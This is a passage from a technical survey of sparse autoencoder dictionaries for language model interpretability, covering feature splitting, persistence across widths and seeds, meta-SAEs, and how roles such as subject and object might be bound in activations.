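for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, where $A$ has the directions as its columns. The strengths for two texts differ in at most $2K$ places, so two different sets of strengths can never produce the same $x$. (The three directions at 120° in the French, dog and tennis example meet this condition for $K=1$ but not for $K=2$, because all three together sum to zero.)

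The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that meets the same condition and reproduces every vector exactly, with $m$ latents of which at most $k$ are active. It assumes that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together somewhere and that their strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions:

- $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$, however many latents the rival has
- if $m < M$, then $k$ must be at least $2K$
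- if $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order.

This seems to conflict with the by-product view, in which one latent for *actor as subject* replaces two active latents and still gives an exact reconstruction. That calculation assumes a fixed ratio between the strengths of *actor* and *subject*. If the strengths vary independently, the vectors spread over part of a plane, and no finite set of single directions can cover it. The theorem excludes the combined latents by assuming this variation.

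Real language does not satisfy the assumption about sets of atoms. For example, no token is both "actor" and "chef". The theorem also does not cover training, since it concerns exact dictionaries that are already given.

### What a limited dictionary recovers

The recovery principle is the more useful result, because it covers dictionaries that are too narrow and only approximately right. Let $p_i$ be the share of training inputs on which atom $i$ is present. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Take a dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity, $k = K$, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It recovers every atom for which

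$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

A dictionary recovers an atom when one of its latents has a decoder direction close to $a_i$ and is active on nearly the same inputs as the atom. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary gets wider, $T(m)$ falls and the recovered set grows from the most common atoms to rarer ones.

The result requires two conditions on the data. First, whenever atom $i$ is present, each other atom must be absent with at least some fixed probability, so that no atom always occurs with another. Second, the strengths must be spread over a range, without bunching at particular values or in fixed ratios. For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are present on every input.

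An example with nouns and roles shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that *actor*, *subject* and *object* are atoms and that $K = 2$. To reconstruct the actor in subject position well at all combinations of strengths, a dictionary must have two latents that span nearly the same plane as *actor* and *subject*. It must also have a pair for the plane of *actor* and *object*. The planes meet only along the *actor* direction, so the two pairs have one latent in common, and its direction must be close to *actor*. The argument needs two active latents, because with $k = 1$ there are no planes to intersect and the combined latents are the best available.

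The guarantee covers relatively few atoms. If the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many. Peng and colleagues report that dictionaries recover far more atoms than this in simulations.

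A further theorem deals with hierarchies, which break the condition that no atom always accompanies another. It considers families of one parent and two children, where the parent is always present with exactly one child. For common enough families, a dictionary with the right sparsity has a latent that is active whenever the parent is present and one for each child. The theorem covers only when the latents are active, because the directions are no longer unique. With parent $i$ and child $j$, for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

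$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides have the same pattern of activity. A negative $\lambda$ would produce absorption, since it moves some of the parent's direction into the child's latent and lowers the parent's activation. The theorem assumes a child can be stronger than its parent. With a parent at 0.2 and a child at 0.9, full absorption would need a parent activation of −0.7, but a latent's activation cannot be negative.

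### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary will reappear in every wider one, that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents, and that sufficiently wide dictionaries will contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. These embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector that a search system can compare with others. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained top-k dictionaries at nine widths from 512 to 131,072.

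**Persistence.** They counted a latent as persistent if every wider dictionary had a partner for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where no two latents could share a partner. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. When the researchers compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The 4,096 width is a favourable one to quote. At 512 the shares by direction were 59.2% and 50.6%, and at 32,768 they were 48.5% and 38.9%, even though only two wider dictionaries remained to match. (Part of the shortfall at 32,768 is down to chance in training, because two Gemini dictionaries of that width with different random seeds matched on only 54.5% of latents.)

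The threshold is low enough to accept some splits as matches, though not chance similarities, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so a latent for *actor as subject* in a wide dictionary could be matched with a latent for "actor" in a narrow one. Comparing activations does not entirely solve this, because a latent that is active in only half the cases where a rare general latent is active, at the same strengths, also has a correlation of about 0.71 with it. Peng and colleagues ran stricter comparisons too, but the figure of about 70% comes from this threshold.

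Dictionaries of width 16,384 were trained on five mixtures of text, including one of datasets that draw on Wikipedia and one of datasets that don't. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match across any two mixtures. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and typically 1%. The dictionaries therefore depend much less on their training data than principal components do, but the shared directions may not be atoms, since a combination of features that is common in both mixtures could get its own latent in both dictionaries.

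The third test used three hierarchies: English words with their first one or two letters, cities with their countries and continents, and species with their biological classification. For each category, the researchers chose the latent and threshold that identified it best on half of the data and scored them on the other half. Average scores at every level of all three hierarchies were highest at width 65,536 or 131,072. The dictionaries identified a city's continent reliably only when the text included a question about it, such as "what continent is Paris in".

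They also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for pairs in which one latent was usually active when a narrower one was, and found 114,762. One chain led from food to potatoes to hash browns, another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. General latents can therefore exist alongside specific ones. But the search accepted pairs in which the general latent was inactive in up to about 30% of the cases where the specific one was active, so some absorption could remain.

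### The letter "a" and the molecular account

On the revised view, but not on the original conjecture, a general latent that disappears through splitting should come back in a still wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues found this for Gemini's representation of words that begin with "a". The table shows, for each of four two-letter beginnings, the share of words on which the best latent for initial "a" was active.

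| Width | Active latents ($k$) | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most of those words. At width 131,072, the dictionary had latents for all four beginnings as well as a general latent for "a". Other letters showed the same U-shape.

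To explain it, Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. Their example has the atoms *pet*, *cat* and *dog*, where every pet is one or the other:

- With one latent, the best direction is $(2a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}} + a_{\text{dog}})/\sqrt{6}$. It is active for every pet, but cannot tell cats from dogs.
- With two latents, the best directions are $(a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}})/\sqrt{2}$. Reconstruction is exact, and no latent is active for all pets.
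- With three latents, the dictionary can have *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately.

The example leaves out a step here. The dictionary with two latents is already exact with one active latent per animal, while the dictionary with three uses two. An extra latent alone therefore gives no reason to separate the atoms. As with *actor* and *subject*, separating them helps only if their relative strength varies and the dictionary's sparsity allows two active latents.

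The latents' directions fit this account. At width 2,048, the latent for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the widest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The median cosine between latents for beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, as expected if they stop sharing a component. On this point the revised view differs most from that of Bricken and colleagues, who expected similar features to keep similar directions because they have similar effects. The decompositions are somewhat circular, though, because Peng and colleagues used latents from the widest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, which makes those latents count as pure by construction.

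Molecules could also explain polysemantic latents. One latent at width 4,096 activated on data transformation, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Its direction was mostly the wide dictionary's *transform* direction, with smaller contributions from the directions for the films, change in general and electrical transformers. But it did not activate on many of the texts that activated the wide dictionary's latent for change. A latent's direction can therefore contain a feature even if the latent does not activate on most of that feature's cases.

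### Width and sparsity

In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues also increased the number of active latents, $k$, with dictionary width. They set $k$ to 32 up to width 4,096, to 64 up to width 32,768 and to 128 above that. The general latent for "a" could therefore have returned because of the larger $k$. To check, they retrained the dictionaries of widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 with $k = 128$, and the U-shape for "a" disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from an overly strict limit on active latents.

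This brings the theory closer to the by-product view than its headline claim implies. On both views, dictionaries combine features when the sparsity setting is too tight. The views differ on what happens when the setting is right, and nobody knows $K$ for a real model. A larger $k$ also did not improve everything. With $k = 128$, persistence at width 4,096 fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Peng and colleagues suggest that $k$ should grow with width, and that the sparsity penalty in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet was too high. If so, the latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, for Alcatraz and other San Francisco sights, would be molecules that share an atom for the region.

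They simulated data with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and exactly eight atoms present on each input, so the right sparsity is known. With $k = 8$, between 94% and 96% of latents persisted by activation at every width, and with parents and children the range was 92% to 99%. Setting $k$ far too low reduced persistence, especially by activation. These results are much better than the 9% recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found with other artificial data, so the results depend a good deal on the set-up. The simulated data also satisfy the postulate by design.

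Real activations may not satisfy this condition. The circle of months, for example, might be a single two-dimensional feature. Peng and colleagues showed that the activations of just twelve month latents on the 366 dates of the year have a similar shape. This makes the circle compatible with atomic features but isn't evidence for them. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the broader claim that a very large catalogue of atomic features would fully describe a model.

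The main limitation of these tests for the question about roles is that they use embedding models. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, while the question concerns activations at individual tokens, which also contain information about position, syntax and the upcoming token. Peng and colleagues suggest that a natural next step is to test the predictions on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

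### *Actor as subject* as an atom

The postulate does not limit what an atom can be. Three arrangements are possible for the 77 occupations in Zhang and McCoy's sentences, and each leads to a different prediction at the noun's own token.

If the model has separate atoms for nouns and roles, and their strengths vary independently, then by the recovery principle a wide dictionary with the right sparsity should have role-neutral latents for common nouns and separate latents for *subject* and *object*. Any latent for a noun in a specific role would be a molecule that combines the two kinds of atom, and it should disappear as width and $k$ increase. The by-product view predicts the opposite for wide dictionaries.

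The atoms could instead be the 154 pairs of noun and role. Role-specific latents should then persist in every wider dictionary, with the pairs for common nouns appearing first. The theory can count these pairs as atoms even if the model adds a noun vector to a role vector, because if the two always have the same relative strength, each sum behaves like a single direction. Whether *actor as subject* is an atom therefore depends on how the strengths vary in the data as well as on how the model builds the vector.

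The model might also have a general atom for "actor", with *actor as subject* and *actor as object* as its children. The theorem on hierarchies covers this kind of family. A wide dictionary should then contain both role-neutral and role-specific latents, although the role-neutral one might be missing at middle widths if the sparsity is too strict.

The theory is consistent with all three, so finding a role-specific latent in one dictionary would not confirm it. A series of dictionaries that varies $k$ separately from width would be more informative. Peng and colleagues did not test roles.

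If the pairs are atoms, the theory also fails to relate *actor as subject* to *actor as object*, beyond the condition that their strengths can be told apart. Under the postulate, they are as unrelated as *actor as subject* and *algebraic geometry*. A model with such atoms would need separate connections from each to the word "actor", and what it learned about actors as subjects would not automatically carry over to actors as objects.

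## The view that no dictionary is the correct one

The by-product view and the atomic view both assume that a language model has a definite set of features that a dictionary could recover. Leask and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders can find such a set. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). Their experiments suggest that narrow dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in wide ones are often not atomic. Other researchers have found that the latents also depend on the random seed and the training text, which counts against uniqueness. On this view, a split reflects how finely one dictionary divides the activations and is weak evidence about the model.

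Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They claim only that training larger sparse autoencoders is unlikely to find them.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could capture information that the narrower one misses, or let the dictionary express the same information with fewer active latents. To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues trained eight L1-penalized dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. They then moved latents from one dictionary into another, a method they call stitching.

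They first add a single latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one, keep everything else fixed and measure the reconstruction error. Suppose the narrow dictionary leaves a residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ on some input, and the added latent has activation $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one. The squared error becomes

$$\|r - f d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot r) + f^2 ,$$

which is lower than before only if $d \cdot r$ is greater than $f/2$. If the narrow dictionary misses the property altogether, the residual still contains it and the error falls. If the narrow dictionary already represents the property, the new latent adds it a second time and the error rises.

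Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for widths 768 and 1,536. They sorted the latents of the wider dictionary by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrower one:

| Highest cosine similarity | Latents that lower the error | Latents that raise the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

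One novel latent responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrow dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%.

Cosine similarity separates the two groups only roughly, since 281 reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 when they repeated the experiment with two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

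Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents, so the researchers swapped latents in groups. They linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, then replaced each linked group in the narrow dictionary with its counterparts from the wide one. Most swaps raised the error a little, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. Some groups were ordinary splits. For example, the narrowest dictionary had one latent for weekdays, while the dictionary with 49,152 latents had separate ones for individual days and a few that covered several days.

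In other groups, one latent in the wide dictionary was similar to several in the narrow one, as if it combined them. The threshold makes these combinations hard to count. An equal sum of two perpendicular directions barely links to both, while an unequal sum links to only one and looks like a split. An equal sum of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel although it contains nothing new. This last case seems rare at these widths, since only 29 novel latents raised the error.

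Under the atomic view too, wider dictionaries should add rarer features, so the novel latents are consistent with it. The combined latents are harder to reconcile with it, and Leask and colleagues examined them in a second experiment.

### Breaking latents into simpler ones

A sparse autoencoder can take any collection of vectors as its training data. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This *meta-SAE* approximates each decoder direction $d_i$ as a sparse sum

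$$d_i \approx \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j ,$$

where the $m_j$ are the directions of 2,304 meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents are active for each latent.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. The rugby latent's meta-latents include ones for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, the researchers showed the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so matching the broad topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

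The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of width 3,072. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary of similar width and retrained the encoder, they could reconstruct the decoder directions almost as well. They concluded that latents in wide dictionaries are often compositions of latents in narrower ones. The by-product view predicts this, and Leask and colleagues also attribute it to the sparsity penalty.

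However, the decomposition is far from complete, since the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remainder may include whatever is specific to each latent. For example, Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a sum of those three properties does not distinguish Einstein from him.

It is also unclear whether the dictionary or the model combined the components. Bricken and colleagues expected the model to give similar directions to features with similar effects. If the model has a separate Einstein feature whose direction is similar to that of its scientist feature, a meta-SAE will find a scientist component in it. The experiment therefore shows that many decoder directions share components, but not that the model represents Einstein only as a sum of them.

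Peng and colleagues would add that the sparsity was too tight. The widest of the eight dictionaries had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. They would expect composite latents under those conditions.

### Changing only the random seed

A dictionary that recovered the model's own features should learn much the same latents whatever random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two top-k dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with different seeds.

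Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

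Training more dictionaries recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent nominally paired with it under another seed responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

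The overlap was smaller in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and larger after longer training. It was also larger for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for top-k dictionaries. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used L1, found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 Small dictionaries of the same width.

Two studies show that the result depends strongly on sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match for it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each sparsity setting on Pythia 70M and required a match in both of the others. Both studies matched latents using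 a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 between decoder directions.

| Study | Sparsity setting | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | L1, about 62 active | 81% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | top-k, $k = 32$ | 62% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | top-k, $k = 64$ | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | top-k, $k = 64$ | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | top-k, $k = 128$ | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | top-k, $k = 256$ | 3% |

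The last row is an extreme case. The activation vectors of Pythia 70M have only 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse. Almost four fifths of the latents were also rarely or never active.

Latents that vary across seeds can still reflect structure in the data. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues ($k = 64$), about 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. But these unstable latents spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run, like different axes drawn on the same plane. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and another 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

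The stable latents seem to depend on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. These results fit a middle position, in which part of a dictionary is reproducible and the rest is one of several equally good descriptions of the same subspace.

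### Changing the training data

The choice of training text appears to matter even more than the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. With OpenWebText as the training data, 55% to 83% of latents had a match when the seed changed, depending on width, compared with 6% to 29% when the dataset changed. The lowest figures all involve TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that lacks most of the topics on the web. But the match between the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, was still only 29%.

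The amount of training text also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Using the same strict standard as Paulo and Belrose, they found that a BatchTopK dictionary shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstructions were close to the reference in quality long before its latents were similar.

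This complicates comparisons between models. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on the Pile with two different seeds shared 54% of their latents for GPT-2 but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the SAEs on just 100 to 150 million tokens, so part of the drop may come from too little training for the larger model.

### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. A narrow dictionary may be better for detecting any mention of sport, while finding mentions of a rare chemical requires a wide one.

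Leask and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They tested how well the best single latent could classify texts in eight datasets, for example by language or by the sentiment of a review. No dictionary width was best on all eight, and accuracy did not rise steadily with width. In a second test, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. Scores on this test tended to fall as width increased, though not at every step.

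Choosing a width by its results requires labelled examples of the concept, but part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they could find concepts nobody had listed. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do not identify the right width for a given task. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a small training set may be enough for someone who only needs good reconstructions, but that anyone who studies individual latents should check that those latents are reproducible.

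### The reply from persistent latents

Peng and colleagues argue that the overlap between dictionaries is more informative than the variation. If about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of width 4,096 have a match in every wider one, the choice of width cannot be entirely arbitrary. But the two sides count different things, and much of their evidence is compatible.

The persistence figure is the share of the narrower dictionary's latents that have a match in the wider one, while stitching is used to find latents in the wider dictionary that have no match in the narrower one. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, 89% of the latents in a dictionary of width 3,072 had a match at width 12,288, but only 26% of the wider dictionary's latents had a match in the narrower one. Because the wider dictionary has four times as many latents, a one-to-one matching could have covered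 at most 25% of them. The same pair of dictionaries can therefore support both "most latents persist" and "most latents are different".

Both sides usually set the threshold at a cosine of 0.7, but they interpret a match differently. Peng and colleagues take it as a sign of persistence, while Leask and colleagues classify the wide latent as a reconstruction latent, which may be a copy, a split or a combination. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder directions to match as well.

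Another difference is that the 70% figure comes from embedding models, while the studies of stitching and seeds used activations at individual tokens. Nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

Sparsity is the hardest difference to resolve. Peng and colleagues attribute splitting mainly to an overly strict limit on active latents, which suggests that a higher $k$ should make dictionaries agree more. The seed studies found that it makes them agree less. This is consistent with the atomic view if those dictionaries already had more active latents than the model has features on a typical input, but there is no independent estimate of how many features a real model uses per input.

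Stability also does not show that a latent is atomic. L1 dictionaries are the most stable in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, yet according to the by-product view, the L1 penalty causes composite latents. Lim and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear under another seed than isolated ones. Clusters of similar directions are typical of split concepts. If some of these clusters come from splitting, different seeds can arrive at the same split, and a persistent latent may just be a combination that is common in the training text.

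### One latent or two for "actor"

On this view, the question of whether "actor" has one latent or two has no answer until someone specifies the dictionary's width and sparsity. Leask and colleagues give the example of a blue square, which a narrow dictionary may represent with two latents and a wider one with a single latent. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, and neither gives the correct count of what the model represents.

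Even at a fixed width and sparsity, training with another seed might split "actor" by role and leave "chef" whole. A single role-specific latent is therefore weak evidence. The share of nouns that split by role at each setting, averaged over several seeds, would be more informative.

Some questions about roles concern the model and do not depend on the dictionary. For example, a probe trained on the activations can test directly whether they contain information about who sees whom.

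A meta-SAE could also help show what a role-specific latent consists of. If the latent for *actor as subject* is a sum of noun and role, it should break down into one part shared with *actor as object* and another shared with *chef as subject*. If the model uses unrelated directions for the actor in the two roles, the decomposition should find no shared part for the noun. Leask and colleagues report no such test for roles.

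## The view that role-specific latents bind an entity to a role

On the binding view, a dictionary has separate latents for *actor as subject* and *actor as object* because the language model uses a different direction for the actor in each role. A single vector can't represent who sees whom without some such difference. Wattenberg and Viégas worked out in 2024 how this difference could affect a dictionary. In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy fitted an explicit formula for the difference to six models. They also propose that a noun's directions in different roles are systematically related, which a list of latents does not show.

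### One vector for a whole sentence

Suppose a model has separate features for nouns and roles, with these directions (leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences):

$$\text{actor} = (1, 0), \quad \text{chef} = (0, 1), \quad \text{subject} = (2, 1), \quad \text{object} = (1, 1).$$

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" both have all four features, so a plain sum gives $(4, 3)$ for each.

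A plain sum is enough at a noun's own token if the vector there holds only that noun, since actor plus subject is $(3, 1)$ and actor plus object is $(2, 1)$. But later tokens often hold more than their own word. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers tried to reproduce GPT-OSS-20B's answers on six tasks by replacing the language model's activations with a formula's output. The formula worked best when each token's vector could contain all the preceding words as well as its own. The vector at "chef" in "the actor will see the chef" may therefore already hold both nouns.

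The activation vector at a full stop seems to hold the whole sentence, as it must if it is to summarise it. The same researchers trained small decoder networks to reconstruct sentences from this vector. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the reconstructions were perfect in all seven language models, at all five depths they tried. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, also read roles from the activations of three language models with near-perfect accuracy, which a plain sum of nouns and roles can't explain.

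A sum of vectors can still preserve who did what if each vector represents a filler in a particular role. In *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) require the vector for *cat as agent* to differ from those for *cat as patient* and *dog as agent*. Adding *cat as agent* to *dog as patient* then gives a different result from adding *dog as agent* to *cat as patient*. They studied the human brain and assumed the bound vectors rather than explaining how a network might build them. The schemes below are proposals for how a network could do so.

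### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas begin with a simple way to encode an ordered pair. Let $x$ be the vector for whatever comes first and $y$ the vector for whatever comes second, and fix two different matrices $A$ and $B$. The pair becomes

$$r = Ax + By .$$

Swapping the two items gives $Ay + Bx$, which is normally a different vector. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, the transformed directions $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are all nearly perpendicular to one another. The inner product of $r$ with $Av_i$ then shows whether concept $i$ is in first place, with a little interference from the others.

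A still simpler version leaves the first item as it is:

$$z = x + Ay .$$

In this version, "the actor will see the chef" becomes $v_{\text{actor}} + Av_{\text{chef}}$, and the reverse sentence becomes $v_{\text{chef}} + Av_{\text{actor}}$.

To see what a dictionary would make of such vectors, suppose there are $m$ concepts and that each occurs in $x$ with probability $1/m$, independently of the rest, and likewise in $y$. Then

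$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i \,(A v_i),$$

where every $a_i$ and $b_i$ is 0 or 1. This is a sparse sum over $2m$ nearly perpendicular directions, with two of them present on average. Nothing in the data marks $v_i$ and $Av_i$ as belonging together. A method that would have recovered the $m$ directions from $x$ alone should therefore recover $2m$ from $z$. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates *echo features*. For Zhang and McCoy's 77 occupations there would be 154 directions.

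The number of directions per concept grows with the number of places the concept can occupy. A list of three items gives three directions per concept, and nested structure gives more. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest encoding a tree by applying one matrix to everything in the left branch and another to everything in the right, and repeating this at each level. A concept that sits to the left and then to the right gets the direction $M_1 M_2 v$, which differs from $M_2 M_1 v$. A tree three levels deep has eight end points, so a concept could have eight directions.

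They describe the argument as conjectural and its setting as idealised, but transformers do something similar. An attention layer takes information from earlier tokens, applies a matrix to it and adds the result to the current token's vector, much like $x + Ay$. However, an attention head's matrix usually has low rank, so it transmits only part of that information, and it may not move $v_i$ far from its original direction. If $Av_i$ stays close to $v_i$, a narrow dictionary might cover both with a single latent.

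Wattenberg and Viégas also propose testing whether one matrix can map a large number of latents to their partners in another role. Such a matrix would be strong evidence for echo features. The test has to include nouns that the researchers did not use to find the matrix, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some matrix will map any 77 independent directions exactly onto any other 77, even if the two sets are unrelated.

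If a meta-SAE found no part shared by *actor as subject* and *actor as object*, that result would be consistent with both echo features and 154 unrelated atoms. Under the additive scheme with a random rotation, the two directions are nearly perpendicular and have no common component, even though the same matrix relates each noun's pair of directions.

### Products of concepts

The second scheme multiplies the two vectors instead of adding them. The outer product $xy^T$ is a table of every entry of $x$ times every entry of $y$. It has $n \times n$ entries, too many for an activation vector of length $n$, so a fixed linear map $\pi$ compresses it:

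$$r = \pi(xy^T) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,\pi(v_i v_j^T).$$

Each ordered pair of concepts now has its own direction, so there are up to $m^2$ directions. With 77 occupations, there are up to 5,929 instead of 154, including one for the actor and the chef in that order.

Wattenberg and Viégas point to a possible example in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues. They found a latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no latent for English prepositions in general. (The by-product view explains the same observation without any product in the model.)

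A dictionary would probably miss many of the rarer combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each word may be common enough to have a latent while the combination is not. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occur once in 10,000 tokens, independently of each other, the combination occurs once in 100 million tokens. By the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to include the combination, eight times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had.

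Under the additive scheme, a rare pair is the sum of two common directions, so it doesn't cause this difficulty. Under the product scheme, the pair has its own direction, and a dictionary without a latent for it leaves much of the information about the pair in the reconstruction error. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden information *dark matter*. They doubt that product schemes fit current architectures as naturally as additive ones, and report that earlier searches for product schemes in trained networks had mixed results.

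### Tensor product representations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical use of products in 1990. In a tensor product representation, the multiplication combines a filler with a role instead of one concept with another, and the bound pairs are then added. Fillers and roles each have a vector, and the code for a structure is

$$E = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\,T} .$$

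The vectors from the start of this section are enough for an example. Binding the actor to the subject role and the chef to the object role gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

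For "the chef will see the actor" the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same four vectors that had the same sum in both sentences now give two different codes.

Reading a filler back out is called *unbinding*. It requires a vector $u$ for each role whose product with that role is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. Here they are $u_{\text{subject}} = (1, -1)$ and $u_{\text{object}} = (-1, 2)$. Multiplying the first code by each of them gives

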